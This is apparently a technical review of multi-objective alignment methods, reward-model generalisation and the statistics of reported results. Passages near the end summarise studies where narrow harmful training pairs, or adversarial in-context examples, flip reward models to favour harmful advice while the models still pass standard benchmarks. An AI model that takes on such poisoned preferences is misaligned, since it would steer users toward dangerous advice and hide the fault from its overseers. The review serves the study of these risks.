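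The first prefix has a true value of 2, because both of its endings have a combined reward of 2. Averaging its values for the separate objectives gives 3.33, so it seems better than the second prefix, which has a value of 3. If the reference model is equally likely to write either prefix, using this average raises the probability of the first to 58%, when it should be 27%.

The helpfulness value is calculated as if the model will go on to write the detailed answer, and the harmlessness value as if it will refuse. No response can do both, so the weighted sum of the two values is too high. By Hölder's inequality, the weighted sum of the optimal values is never lower than the true combined value, and the two are equal only when the objectives' rewards differ by the same amount for every possible ending.

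The drift penalty limits the problem. In this example, adding the values gives the right order when η is above about 1.6. Lower settings make the problem worse, and Carleton and colleagues used η = 1/12 in one experiment. At that setting, the first prefix would seem to be worth 3.94, and the model would almost always choose it.

Values based on the reference model don't have this problem, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. The first prefix averages 2 on each objective, so its weighted sum is correctly 2. But, as with prefix A, these values are too low for a prefix whose good endings are rare without steering.

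In the first round of training, MAVIS estimates the reward for each objective if the reference model writes the rest of the response. These values add up exactly, but they don't account for how later tokens will be steered. Later rounds account for that steering as if each objective alone controlled it, so the weighted sum is no longer exact. MAVIS still did as well as PPO trained directly on the weighted rewards, so this error was probably not severe in those tests. A value model that predicted the joint distribution of all the rewards would avoid the error, and developers could use it to calculate the optimal value for any weights, as Q♯ does for a single reward.

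### Mixing separately tuned models

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start from language models that developers have already tuned, one for each objective. Their method, multi-objective decoding or MOD, multiplies the models' probabilities for each token, raising each to the power of the user's weight:

π(token | s) ∝ Πₘ πₘ(token | s)^λₘ

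The software then picks the most probable token. Each tuned model already reflects its own reward, so MOD needs no reward model or value model while answering. In a safety test, Shi and colleagues used DPO to train one model on comparisons of which response was better and another on comparisons of which was safer. Combining them with MOD gave a slightly worse Pareto front than a method that retrains for every set of weights.

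For perfectly tuned models, multiplying the probabilities is equivalent to adding the values, because each model's probabilities already contain its optimal values. MOD therefore has the same error. In the example, the helpfulness model and the harmlessness model each write the first prefix 58% of the time, because each can finish it with an ending that suits its own objective. The mixture therefore favors that prefix too, but both endings are worse overall than the careful answer.

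Rewarded soups average the models' parameters, so the models need the same architecture and starting point, while MOD needs only a shared vocabulary. Shi and colleagues used MOD to combine 13-billion-parameter models with a 7-billion-parameter one, and their best mixture reduced toxic output on a standard test to nearly zero while improving results in coding, mathematics and reasoning. MOD can also steer away from an objective by giving it a negative weight, as long as all the weights add up to one. Its main drawback is memory use, since every tuned model has to run for every token.

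### Token-level reward models

An autoregressive reward model is a language model whose log probabilities serve as rewards. The score of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and training uses comparisons:

loss = −log σ(β · [log π_θ(preferred response) − log π_θ(rejected response)])

This is the DPO loss without the reference model. Because the score is a sum over tokens, the reward model can score every possible next token in a single run.

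GenARM trains one such model for each objective and multiplies the frozen language model's probabilities by theirs. Suppose two tokens are equally likely at first. The helpfulness model gives them 80% and 20%, and the harmlessness model gives them 30% and 70%. With equal weights and full-strength steering, the first token's probability becomes 57%. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 reduce it to 40%. GenARM rescales the probabilities at each token without accounting for how the possible endings differ, so it too only approximates the best balance for whole responses.

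Running a separate reward model for each objective takes time. PARM uses a single model with a small block of parameters for each objective, and mixes the blocks according to the user's weights. UniARM replaces the blocks with one set of features shared by all objectives, and the user's weights determine how much to scale and shift each feature. In a test with three objectives, writing 128 tokens took 18.6 seconds with GenARM, which runs a separate reward model for each objective, and 8.7 seconds with either PARM or UniARM.

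Xie and colleagues train UniARM by drawing random weights for the objectives at each step and multiplying the loss on each objective's comparisons by its weight. With two objectives, this loss doesn't account for how much the responses differ. If the first response is more helpful, the second is more harmless, and helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, the loss is lowest when the model gives the first a 70% probability of being preferred. This is true whether the first response is mildly rude or extremely dangerous. UniARM partly corrects this with a second loss term, which uses the reward models' scores to decide which response is better overall for the chosen weights. Adding this term improved the results modestly.

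Small reward models can also guide larger language models. UniARM's 7-billion-parameter reward model steered a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca and gave a better Pareto front than GenARM or PARM did with the same language model.

### Protecting the worst-off objective

A method can try to make the lowest reward as high as possible instead of using fixed weights. Carleton and colleagues describe robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), which combines separate value models in this way. Suppose one response scores 4 and 1 on two objectives, and another scores 2 on both. The first ranks higher under equal weights, with an average of 2.5 to 2, but the second ranks higher under RMOD's goal because its lowest score is higher.

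Maximizing the lowest score protects a neglected objective without asking the user for weights. But it requires scores that are comparable across objectives, which reward models trained on comparisons don't provide. If we add 10 to every helpfulness score, harmlessness is always the lowest, and helpfulness no longer affects the model's choices. With a weighted sum, the same change would have no effect on those choices.

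### Objectives as players in a game

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, treat the objectives as players who compete to influence the language model. Their method, CAGE, takes the 50 most likely next tokens. Each player offers an incentive for each token, up to the user's weight times that objective's score. The language model's probabilities become

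π(token) ∝ π_ref(token) · exp(total incentive for the token / τ)

A player has to pay its offer whenever the model writes the token, so it has a reason to offer less than the maximum. The software searches for a set of offers where no player would gain by changing its own offer.

For example, suppose two tokens are equally likely, τ = 0.25, and a single objective scores the first token 1 and the second 0. Adding the full score would raise the first token's probability to 98%. In the game, the objective's best offer is about 0.2, which raises the probability to 69%.

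Suppose two objectives both score the first token 1, and the user gives each a weight of 0.5. The weighted score is still 1, but each player's best offer is zero, so the token's probability stays at 50%. Each player would benefit from the other's offer without making one, which economists call free riding. The result therefore depends on how the developer divides up the objectives, and two objectives that agree can have less influence than one.

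Chen and colleagues argue that a weighted sum hides conflicts between objectives. But according to one of their theorems, the game's outcome maximises the user's weighted sum minus two penalties, one for drift and one for making any candidate token much less likely. The game would then change how strongly the scores affect the model, but the user's weights would still decide the balance between objectives.

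The researchers call CAGE training-free, which is true of its balancing step. The method still needs a trained token-level reward model for each objective, or a single model that takes the objectives' weights as input.

### Measuring a Pareto front

Researchers compare methods by running each one with many sets of weights and plotting the average reward for each objective. Each set of weights gives one point, and the best trade-offs among these points form the measured Pareto front. A method is better if its front reaches higher rewards and its points are well spread, so that small changes in the weights lead to small changes in behaviour.

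Hypervolume summarises the front in one number. With two objectives, it is the area between the front and a reference point that is worse than every result. If the points are (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1) and the reference point is (0, 0), the area is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 11. Without the middle point it would be 7, so that point increases the hypervolume by 57%. If the reference point is (−10, −10), the same point increases the hypervolume from 187 to 191, or 2%. Percentage gains therefore depend heavily on the choice of reference point.

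Two of the papers report hypervolumes for the same task, which balances helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Method | Xie and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MOD | 88.7 | 114.1 |
| GenARM | 97.7 | 110.7 |
| PARM | 109.0 | 102.6 |
| UniARM | 129.2 | – |
| CAGE | – | 261.3 |

The papers rank the three shared methods in opposite orders. If the fronts are otherwise alike, different reference points can't be the only reason, so the researchers probably also trained or ran the methods differently. For example, Chen and colleagues describe MOD as combining models' parameters, although it combines their predictions. We can't conclude from the table that CAGE is better than UniARM.

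Chen and colleagues also say that CAGE improves hypervolume by more than 200%, but the table shows an increase of 129% over MOD, the best of the other methods. On a second task with three objectives, CAGE scored 7.26 and GenARM 7.17, but CAGE did worse at balancing harmlessness and humour.

In a separate test on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, Carleton and colleagues report that MAVIS's responses received 36% more helpfulness reward than PARM's when both methods pursued only helpfulness, and 22% more harmlessness reward when both pursued only harmlessness. These percentages also depend on an arbitrary zero point. When the judge model compared the two methods' responses with the two objectives weighted equally, MAVIS won 52% of the time, which is close to a tie.

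### Steering to a chosen level

Sometimes a user wants a moderate amount of a quality, such as an explanation that is neither too simple nor too complex. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, adapt RE-Control for this purpose. Their method, Pre-Control, trains a value function with a separate output for each attribute. It then edits the hidden state to reduce

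Σₘ wₘ (Vₘ(hidden state) − targetₘ)²

RE-Control always moves the state towards higher values, while Pre-Control can also move it towards lower ones. If Pre-Control predicts a complexity of 3 and the user wants 2, it moves the state towards lower complexity, making smaller changes as the prediction approaches 2.

The researchers tested this with five attributes, each scored from 0 to 4, on two language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They kept only prompts where the unedited response had missed the target, and counted a success when all five scores matched the targets exactly. Success rates ranged from 6.6% to 30.7%, higher in every case than those of prompting, RE-Control and other editing methods. The 30.7% rate was on coding tasks with a target of 2 for every attribute, where the next-best method reached 16.7%.

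Matching five scores at once is a strict test, but the benefit of editing was uneven when measured by average distance from the target. Editing reduced the average total distance over the five attributes from 2.95 to 1.95 in that coding test, but only from 2.19 to 2.16 in a test on general questions with the same language model.

One weakness of Pre-Control is that its value function predicts only an average score. If a hidden state leads equally often to responses with complexity 0 and 4, its predicted complexity is 2. If the target is also 2, Pre-Control would not change the state, even though every response would miss the target. Predicting how much the scores vary, as well as their average, would reveal the problem.

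Developers can also use targets to explore a Pareto front faster. Pre-Control starts with ordinary responses, finds gaps between the best ones, and steers new responses towards those gaps. For coherence and complexity, this took 0.4 GPU-hours and gave a hypervolume of 12.7, while a search over a regular grid took 3.3 GPU-hours and gave a hypervolume of 7.5.

### Fine-tuning on conflicting comparisons

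RACO (reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives) fine-tunes the language model directly on a set of comparisons for each objective, without a value function or reward model. It does so even when the better response for one objective is the worse one for another.

The simplest approach is to add up a DPO loss for each objective, but a training step that reduces the total can make one objective worse. Suppose a model has two parameters. The direction that most improves helpfulness is (4, 0), and the one that most improves harmlessness is (−1, 1). Their sum, (3, 1), improves helpfulness but makes harmlessness worse, because its dot product with the harmlessness direction is negative: 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2. A step in the direction (1, 2) would improve both. RACO adjusts training steps to reduce such conflicts while taking into account the weight the user gives each objective.

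Working directly from comparisons avoids the errors of a separate reward model. But RACO changes the language model's parameters, so a user who wants a different balance needs a model trained differently. The adjusted steps also help only while some change could improve every objective. Once the model is on the Pareto front, someone still has to choose which objectives to favor.

### What weights cannot express

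The weights on different objectives have a clear meaning only if the objectives' scores are on comparable scales. If one reward model's scores are twice as spread out as another's, equal weights give the first objective twice the influence. Users would probably find it easier to compare a few sample responses than to choose between weights of 0.6 and 0.7.

Some reasonable compromises also can't be reached by changing the weights. Suppose the only possible responses score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.8, 1.8) on helpfulness and safety. The third is on the Pareto front, since neither of the others beats it on both objectives. But if the weights sum to 1, its weighted score is always 1.8, while one of the extreme responses scores at least 2, so the balanced response never ranks first. A user who wants every answer to be reasonably helpful and reasonably safe may still prefer it.

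Weights also can't express a hard limit on harm, because enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. Suppose a safe answer to a dangerous question scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, while a harmful answer scores 7 and −3. With equal weights, the harmful answer gets the higher total, 2.0 to 1.5. Changing the weights to 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness puts the safe answer ahead, but the same weights can favor refusing an innocent question. If a full answer to that question scores 3 and 1.5 and a refusal scores 0 and 2.5, the refusal gets the higher total, 2.0 to 1.8.

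Carleton and colleagues describe two methods that replace the weights with limits. One maximises a main objective while keeping the others within set limits. The other uses a value model that also predicts how likely a response is to break a limit.

That second prediction matters because a good average doesn't rule out rare disasters. A prefix with an average harmlessness of 1.9 might always lead to a response that scores 1.9, or it might lead to a score of 2 in 99% of cases and −8 in the rest. Optimal values reflect the danger even less, since they are calculated as if steering will avoid the bad endings. A limit based on predicted risk can still fail when the prediction is wrong, so developers who need a firm limit would also have to check the finished response before the user sees it.

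## Do scores learned from preferences stay accurate in new domains?

Scores learned from preferences usually lose some accuracy in new domains. When tested on an unfamiliar dataset with the same broad aim, reward models were about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than models trained on that dataset, and almost 14 points less accurate in the worst case. Narrow training data seems to cause more of this loss than the pairwise format or the use of a single score.

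### Five kinds of change

Researchers use the word "generalisation" for several different changes, and a model can cope with one of them and fail at another.

- **New prompts from the same source.** Developers hold back part of a dataset and test on it, so the labellers and their instructions stay the same.
- **A new dataset.** The prompts, the writers of the responses and the labellers' instructions may all change, even if both datasets claim to measure helpfulness.
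- **New weights on known objectives.** A user wants a different balance between, say, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the model has learned from labels for both.
- **A new objective.** A user wants something the training labels never covered, or even the opposite of what they rewarded.
- **A new underlying model.** The score has to judge responses from a language model that wrote none of the training data.

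Switching to another language model is easier with a reward model, which takes text as input, than with a value function like RE-Control's, which takes hidden states. Another model's hidden states have different meanings and often a different length, so developers would have to retrain the value function.

### From one dataset to another

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained each reward model on only one dataset, then tested it on others with the same aim. Three datasets covered helpfulness and three harmlessness. The tables show how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on each dataset's original labels, gave the preferred response the higher score.

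| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
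| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 fell from 79.3% accuracy on its own test set to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic Helpful is hard to predict, and even the model trained on it reached only 72.6%. Training on a different dataset therefore accounts for about 12 points of the 18-point drop.

Measured this way, the average loss was 5.2 points across all the pairs of datasets and two model families, Llama and Qwen. The loss was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The PKU-SafeRLHF test set lowers the harmlessness average because models trained on either of the other harmlessness datasets predicted its labels better than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, perhaps because its training labels are noisier than its test labels. Without that test set, the average loss for harmlessness was 5.9 points.

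With only six datasets, we can't say with confidence what predicts the size of the loss. The largest losses, from 11.6 to 13.9 points, came when models were trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, or the reverse. These two datasets also look the least alike. The average preferred response has 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long. The amount of training data predicted the loss poorly. RAIL has 7,862 training pairs and PKU-SafeRLHF has 26,874, yet the models trained on RAIL transferred much better.

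The labellers' standards also differ. Anthropic's labellers chose between two responses, HelpSteer3's graded how strongly they preferred one, and GPT-4 provided the judgements for UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues note that all these differences occur together, so their experiments can't separate their effects.

A model with the same loss function and single scalar output predicted preferences in Anthropic Helpful 12 points better after training on that dataset's own comparisons. This helps rule out the pairwise format and the scalar output as causes of the lower accuracy, so the problem lay in what the HelpSteer3 comparisons covered. Broader data may also explain why joint training on ratings and comparisons improved accuracy on new datasets, since the ratings came from an additional source. However, more data can't settle genuine disagreements between labellers.

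### Small teachers and large students

The paper mainly covers weak-to-strong training, in which a small model supervises a larger one. Researchers use it to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Le and colleagues trained a small reward model on half of a dataset's labels, used it to estimate the probability of each preference in the other half, and trained a larger model on those estimates.

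Accuracy on familiar data could be a misleading guide to accuracy in new domains. When trained on HelpSteer3 with Llama models, three existing methods scored 75.7%, 71.9% and 58.4% on HelpSteer3's test pairs. On Anthropic Helpful, they scored 54.4%, 61.0% and 62.9%, which reversed their ranking. The method that scored best on HelpSteer3 did little better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful.

The weak labels did less harm than the change of dataset. With the simplest method, the student lost an average of 6.4 points on new datasets. A model trained on the original labels would have lost 5.2 of those points, so the weak labels account for the other 1.2.

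The researchers suspect that fine-tuning replaces broadly useful features in the language model with features that matter only in the training dataset. Their remedy, called ANCHOR, adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = preference loss + λ · (average squared distance between the hidden states of the trained and original models)

This resembles the drift penalty in RLHF but limits changes in hidden states. It reduced the average loss on new datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points, and weak labels caused almost none of the remaining loss. It also helped the reward model pick the best of four UltraFeedback responses, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. After training on HelpSteer3, the reward model picked correctly 45.2% of the time with the simplest method and 48.9% with ANCHOR.

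Even with ANCHOR, some transfers to new domains went poorly. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its small teacher's 59.4%. A Qwen model of the student's size trained on the original labels also scored below the teacher, at 58.4%. The penalty can preserve what the language model had already learned, but it can't supply preferences missing from the training data.

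### When the prompt states the preference

Le and colleagues kept the broad aim fixed. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) instead tests whether reward models can adjust when different prompts call for different styles. Its benchmark of 1,097 items covers chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

For each item, language models wrote four responses to the same request, varying the formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each quality had five levels, and the intended styles of any two responses differed by at least eight levels in total. A language model then compared the four responses and wrote a prompt to suit each one. For a request to define armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition, and another asked for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Two rewordings of each prompt brought the total to 12 per item.

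Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts for which the intended response scores higher than all three others, so guessing would give 25%. Pairwise accuracy compares the intended response with one other at a time, so guessing would give 50%.

A reward model that always ranked the same four responses in the same order, whatever the prompt, would do no better than guessing. Each response is the right answer to one of four prompts, so the model's top-ranked response would be right for one prompt in four, a best-of-N accuracy of 25%. Comparing the right answer with the other three responses for each prompt gives 12 comparisons, of which the model would get six correct (3 + 2 + 1 + 0), or 50%. A model must therefore use the prompt to score above these levels.

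The researchers tested 24 reward models and measured how often a model ranked all four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt. By chance, this would happen 0.2% of the time.

| Model | Method | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy | Same order for all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Ranks all four responses at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Gives each response a trained score | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
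| Qwen3-235B | Writes a score for each response | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

The most accurate model in the best-of-N test, a general language model that read all four responses together, chose the best one only 49.27% of the time, though this was almost twice the rate expected from guessing. Skywork's much smaller reward model, which scores each response separately, was only 0.11 percentage points less accurate and ranked responses far more consistently.

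This is useful evidence about the scalar output because each prompt has one intended winner and the preferences don't form a cycle, so a single score per response can represent the right answer. Letting a model compare all the responses directly gave no meaningful gain in accuracy. Removing the separate reward model didn't help either, as a DPO model reached 55.4% pairwise accuracy, compared with 62.7% for a conventional reward model built on the same language model.

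Narrow training data is a more likely cause. Most preference data record which response is better overall, and probably contain few cases where a terse or casual answer wins because the user asked for one. Zhou and Li tested existing models without retraining them on more varied preferences, so their results can't confirm this.

The scores may also understate what the models could do for real users. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the quality checks, while people inspected a random 20% of the items. If a prompt doesn't clearly favour the intended response, a reward model can lose a point for a reasonable choice.

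### Faults can spread too

A reward model can also apply a learned preference too broadly. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned reward models on 1,000 pairs in which the labels favoured plausible but harmful advice. Each model's pairs came from a single field, either medicine or finance. In one medical pair, a two-year-old has just had a first seizure with a fever. The preferred response says there is usually no need for the emergency department, and the rejected one says the child should see a doctor that day.

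The researchers then tested the models on eight fields of advice, using pairs from a different language model so that the reward models couldn't rely on the first language model's writing style. The table shows how often a Llama-based Skywork reward model gave the harmful response the higher score.

| Fine-tuning data | All eight fields of advice | General open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% |
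| Harmful medical advice | 87.6% | 16.9% |
| Harmful financial advice | 97.6% | 36.9% |
| Polite medical advice (control) | 9.5% | 0.1% |

Training on harmful medical advice made the model score harmful answers higher in other fields too, including careers, law and home safety. Across the seven fields outside its training data, it scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs. The figure was 97% for the version trained on harmful financial advice. Researchers had already observed this broad effect of narrow harmful training, called emergent misalignment, in language models that generate text.

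The spread was weaker on general questions, where both models still scored the sound response higher in most pairs, though results varied widely by question. The finance version scored the harmful response higher in 90% of pairs about a husband and 68% of pairs about making a quick buck, both of which resemble requests for advice, but in only 3% of pairs about historical figures.

The control model was trained on pairs in which both responses gave sound medical advice and the labels favoured the politer one. It still preferred the harmful response in 9.5% of the advice pairs. The politer responses were often less specific, and the harmful ones were often reassuring, so the control may have learned a weaker form of the same preference.

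On RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark and the harder successor to RewardBench, the two harmful versions scored about 5 points below the original model's 83.8%. Their safety scores fell by 7 and 11 points but stayed above 85%. A developer who downloaded one of these models and checked only the overall score could easily miss the fault.

A reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the last token. The score is positive when the angle between that state and a fixed direction is less than 90 degrees, and negative when it is more. In the original model, the angle averaged 77.9 degrees for sound answers and 92.8 for harmful ones, a gap of almost 15 degrees. Fine-tuning on polite advice shrank the gap to 1.2 degrees, but sound answers stayed closer to the fixed direction. Fine-tuning on harmful advice reversed the order, leaving harmful answers 1.1 to 1.4 degrees closer than sound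 ones.

Even when the content of the narrow training was harmless, in the control, the average difference between the scores of sound and harmful responses fell from 37 to 3. This hardly affects accuracy, which depends only on which score is higher. But with the same drift penalty, the compressed scores would produce much weaker alignment, because the best model's probabilities depend on the reward divided by η.

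The content of the labels caused the reversal, because the control used the same pairwise format, number of pairs and training settings. The scalar output may have made the reward model's preferences easier to reverse. When Puri and Prakash used DPO to train the underlying Llama language model on the same harmful pairs, its preference for harmful answers rose from 25% to between 67% and 71%. The comparison is rough, because they measured the language model's preferences by the average token probability in each response rather than by a scalar score.

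They didn't train a language model with the faulty reward models, so we don't know how much the fault would affect its answers. They also tested only two reward models, both from Skywork, and ran most versions just once.

### Learning a new preference from examples

Developers can also adapt a reward model at the time of use, without changing its weights. In this method, called in-context learning, they put a few example comparisons in the model's prompt, followed by the response it has to score.

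In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) tested existing reward models with such examples and found no gain, so they trained a new kind of model to use them. For each response, the new model outputs a score and a measure of confidence. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores of two responses into the probability that one is preferred to the other. The two confidence values determine how certain the model is about that probability. The model represents both the probability and its certainty with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1.

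Training rewards the model for predicting the recorded choice and penalises it for certainty when it has seen few examples:

loss = −(average of log z) + (λ/N) · KL(predicted distribution ‖ uniform distribution)

Here z is the preference probability, N is the number of examples, and the uniform distribution represents complete uncertainty. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss on a single pair, this loss has a finite optimum. With λ = 0.1, the average probability at that optimum is 11/12 (about 92%) after one example and 99.4% after 16.

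On RM-Bench, the model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 70.2% without any examples, so the method needed many examples to match it. The examples came from the domain being tested, so these scores measure how well the model adapts to a domain, not how accurate it is in one it knows nothing about. On coding, accuracy was only 55.4% even with 64 examples.

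A better test of transfer used examples from a safety dataset and measured the model's choices on moral dilemmas from another source. The researchers reversed some of the labels and checked whether the model's choices changed in the same proportion. If they reversed 30% of the labels, for instance, the model should follow the reversed preference on 30% of the dilemmas. With 64 examples, the model missed this target by 7.6 percentage points on average.

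The model can also adjust the balance between known objectives. When more of the examples favoured answering, it became better at recognising requests that deserve an answer and worse at recognising those that deserve a refusal. Users could change the balance without setting numerical weights, though the researchers had to supply examples of both kinds.

The same flexibility creates a risk, because anyone who controls the examples can reverse the model's preferences without changing its weights. When every example favoured the more harmful or dishonest response, the model followed that preference in up to 89% of new pairs. By comparison, Puri and Prakash needed 1,000 training pairs to reverse a reward model's preferences.

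Hong and colleagues also used the reward model to train a small language model in mathematics. They gave the reward model eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, none from the training problems, as examples of what to favour. The resulting language model solved 53.8% of 500 test problems, compared with 51.4% after training with a Bradley–Terry model and 50.4% with a program that checked the final answers. With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the ranking could be due to chance. The result is still encouraging because eight pairs were enough for useful training.

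### New people and response times

The people whose preferences a model has to predict can change too. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue that example comparisons alone aren't enough for a model to adapt to someone with unfamiliar tastes. They represent a person's tastes as a list of weights on the features of a response.

The proof covers a simple one-layer transformer, which averages the example choices and then applies a fixed linear formula. Averaging obscures how strong a preference is. Suppose we count +1 when a person chooses the first of two responses and −1 when they choose the second. If the scores differ by 1.1, the average is 0.50. At 2.2 it is 0.80, and at 4.4 it is 0.98. The score difference doubles each time, but the average rises by 0.30 and then by only 0.18, and no fixed linear formula can recover the score differences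 for every person.

The obstacle in the paper's proof comes from the transformer's simple formula, although the paper describes it as a fundamental limit of binary choices. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, an ordinary statistical fit to enough varied comparisons could recover a new person's weights.

Their solution is to record how long people take to choose. In a standard model of decisions, people choose faster when their preference is stronger, and

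score difference = ½ · (average choice / average response time)

For a difference of 1.1, the average choice is 0.50 and the average time is 0.23 in the model's units. Dividing 0.50 by 0.23 and halving the result recovers the difference of about 1.1. This gives developers a way to use the clue that Halpern and colleagues suggested.

Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on simulated people of two types and tested it on a third. When the model learned from choices alone, its accuracy fell from 92.5% on the familiar types to 69.4% on the new one. When the training data also included response times, accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 87.5%. The choice-only model's larger drop may also reflect training on only two types of people.

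The gain from response times was smaller with real data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. Given 16 example choices, GPT-2 correctly predicted 63.1% of new people's choices without response times and 70.5% with them. Response times would be harder to interpret for preferences between long responses, because people also need time to read, and a slow answer might reflect a difficult text instead of a weak preference.

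## Does steering by a value function still work outside its training domain?

Steering by a value function probably still works when the new prompts resemble the training prompts, but few experiments have tested this and the measured gains are small. Pref-CTRL kept a lead of about two percentage points over RE-Control on two datasets outside their training data, and RE-Control beat other steering methods on a third. The Pref-CTRL test has no results for unsteered models, so we can't tell how much steering helped there.

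### What the value function has to get right

RE-Control uses only the slope of its value function, so some errors in a new domain don't change its edits. For example, if the predictions are 3 points too high for every state, the slope stays the same. Such an error doesn't affect reweighting tokens by value either, because a constant added to every candidate's value cancels out.

Errors in the direction of the slope matter more. Suppose a hidden state has two features, detail and caution. A value function trained on Reddit answers rises by 1.0 for each unit of detail and by 0.1 for each unit of caution. On dangerous requests, however, each unit of detail lowers the answer's true value by 0.5, and each unit of caution raises it by 1.0. An edit along the learned slope then changes the true value by 1.0 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 1.0 = −0.4, so steering makes the answer worse. If the learned slope were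 0.6 for detail and 0.5 for caution, the change would be +0.2.

Small edits help whenever the learned and true gradients point less than 90 degrees apart, so a value function can be quite inaccurate and still be useful. Large edits are riskier, and Pref-CTRL takes 100 steps at every token. Ashrafi and colleagues acknowledge that the best step size and number of steps may vary between domains, but they tested new datasets with the same settings they used for HH-RLHF.

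### Pref-CTRL on two new datasets

The researchers tested their value functions on PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar without retraining them. PKU-SafeRLHF covers 19 categories of harm. Nectar takes prompts from a mix of sources and includes several responses to each from different language models, ranked by GPT-4. The table shows how often a judge preferred the steered response to the dataset's preferred response.

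| Trained on | Tested on | Judge | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 81.00% | 83.00% |
| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | DeepSeek | 73.00% | 75.00% |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 78.00% | 80.00% |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | DeepSeek | 65.00% | 67.00% |
| HH-RLHF | Nectar | Llama | 30.67% | 32.33% |
| HH-RLHF | Nectar | DeepSeek | 33.67% | 35.67% |

Pref-CTRL's lead on the new datasets is about as large as on the datasets used in training. GPT-5.1, whose judgments showed the smallest lead on the training datasets, did not judge the new ones. The table also doesn't mark statistical significance or name the language model that the researchers steered.

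A bigger problem is that the published figures leave out the unsteered model, so readers can't tell whether steering improved the answers on PKU-SafeRLHF. If the unsteered model beat the preferred response on 70% of the prompts, then both methods transferred well, according to the Llama judge. If it did so on 85%, both methods made the answers worse, though Pref-CTRL did so by a smaller amount.

On harmful questions, the value functions trained on SHP had higher win rates than those trained on HH-RLHF, by 3 points with one judge and 8 with the other. This is surprising because HH-RLHF includes comparisons for harmlessness, while SHP consists of ordinary Reddit advice. The gap could be due to chance, or to different language models if the researchers didn't steer the same one in both tests.

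### How precise are these win rates?

Ashrafi and colleagues say they sampled 1,000 prompts from each dataset, but a single pass over 1,000 prompts would give 30.6% or 30.7%, not the reported 30.67%. All four Nectar figures fit a total of 300 judgements, with 92, 97, 101 and 107 wins. The researchers may have used 300 prompts, or averaged three runs of 100 prompts each.

All eight PKU-SafeRLHF figures are whole percentages. With 1,000 prompts, only about one result in ten would be, so this is very unlikely to be chance. Either the test used far fewer prompts, perhaps 100, or the researchers rounded the results.

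The sample size matters because the gains are small. The standard error of a win rate p measured on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a win rate near 31%, this is about 2.7 points with 300 prompts and 1.5 points with 1,000. If each method had answered its own set of 300 prompts, the difference between their win rates would have a standard error of about 3.8 points, twice the reported gain.

Both methods answered the same prompts, so a paired test could be more precise. Only prompts where their results differ add noise to the comparison. If the results differed on 30 of 300 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √30/300, or about 1.8 percentage points.

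Pref-CTRL's gains over RE-Control on Nectar would be hard to tell from chance. With the DeepSeek judge, Pref-CTRL won six more prompts than RE-Control. If the methods differed on 30 prompts and Pref-CTRL won 18 of them, two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. With the Llama judge, Pref-CTRL led by five prompts. Even in the most favourable case, where it won those five and tied on all the others, a split that uneven would happen by chance 6% of the time.

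A two-point gain on PKU-SafeRLHF could mean a net gain of two prompts out of 100 or 20 out of 1,000. The larger sample would make the gain much more convincing, but if 60 prompts improved and 40 got worse, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 6% of the time.

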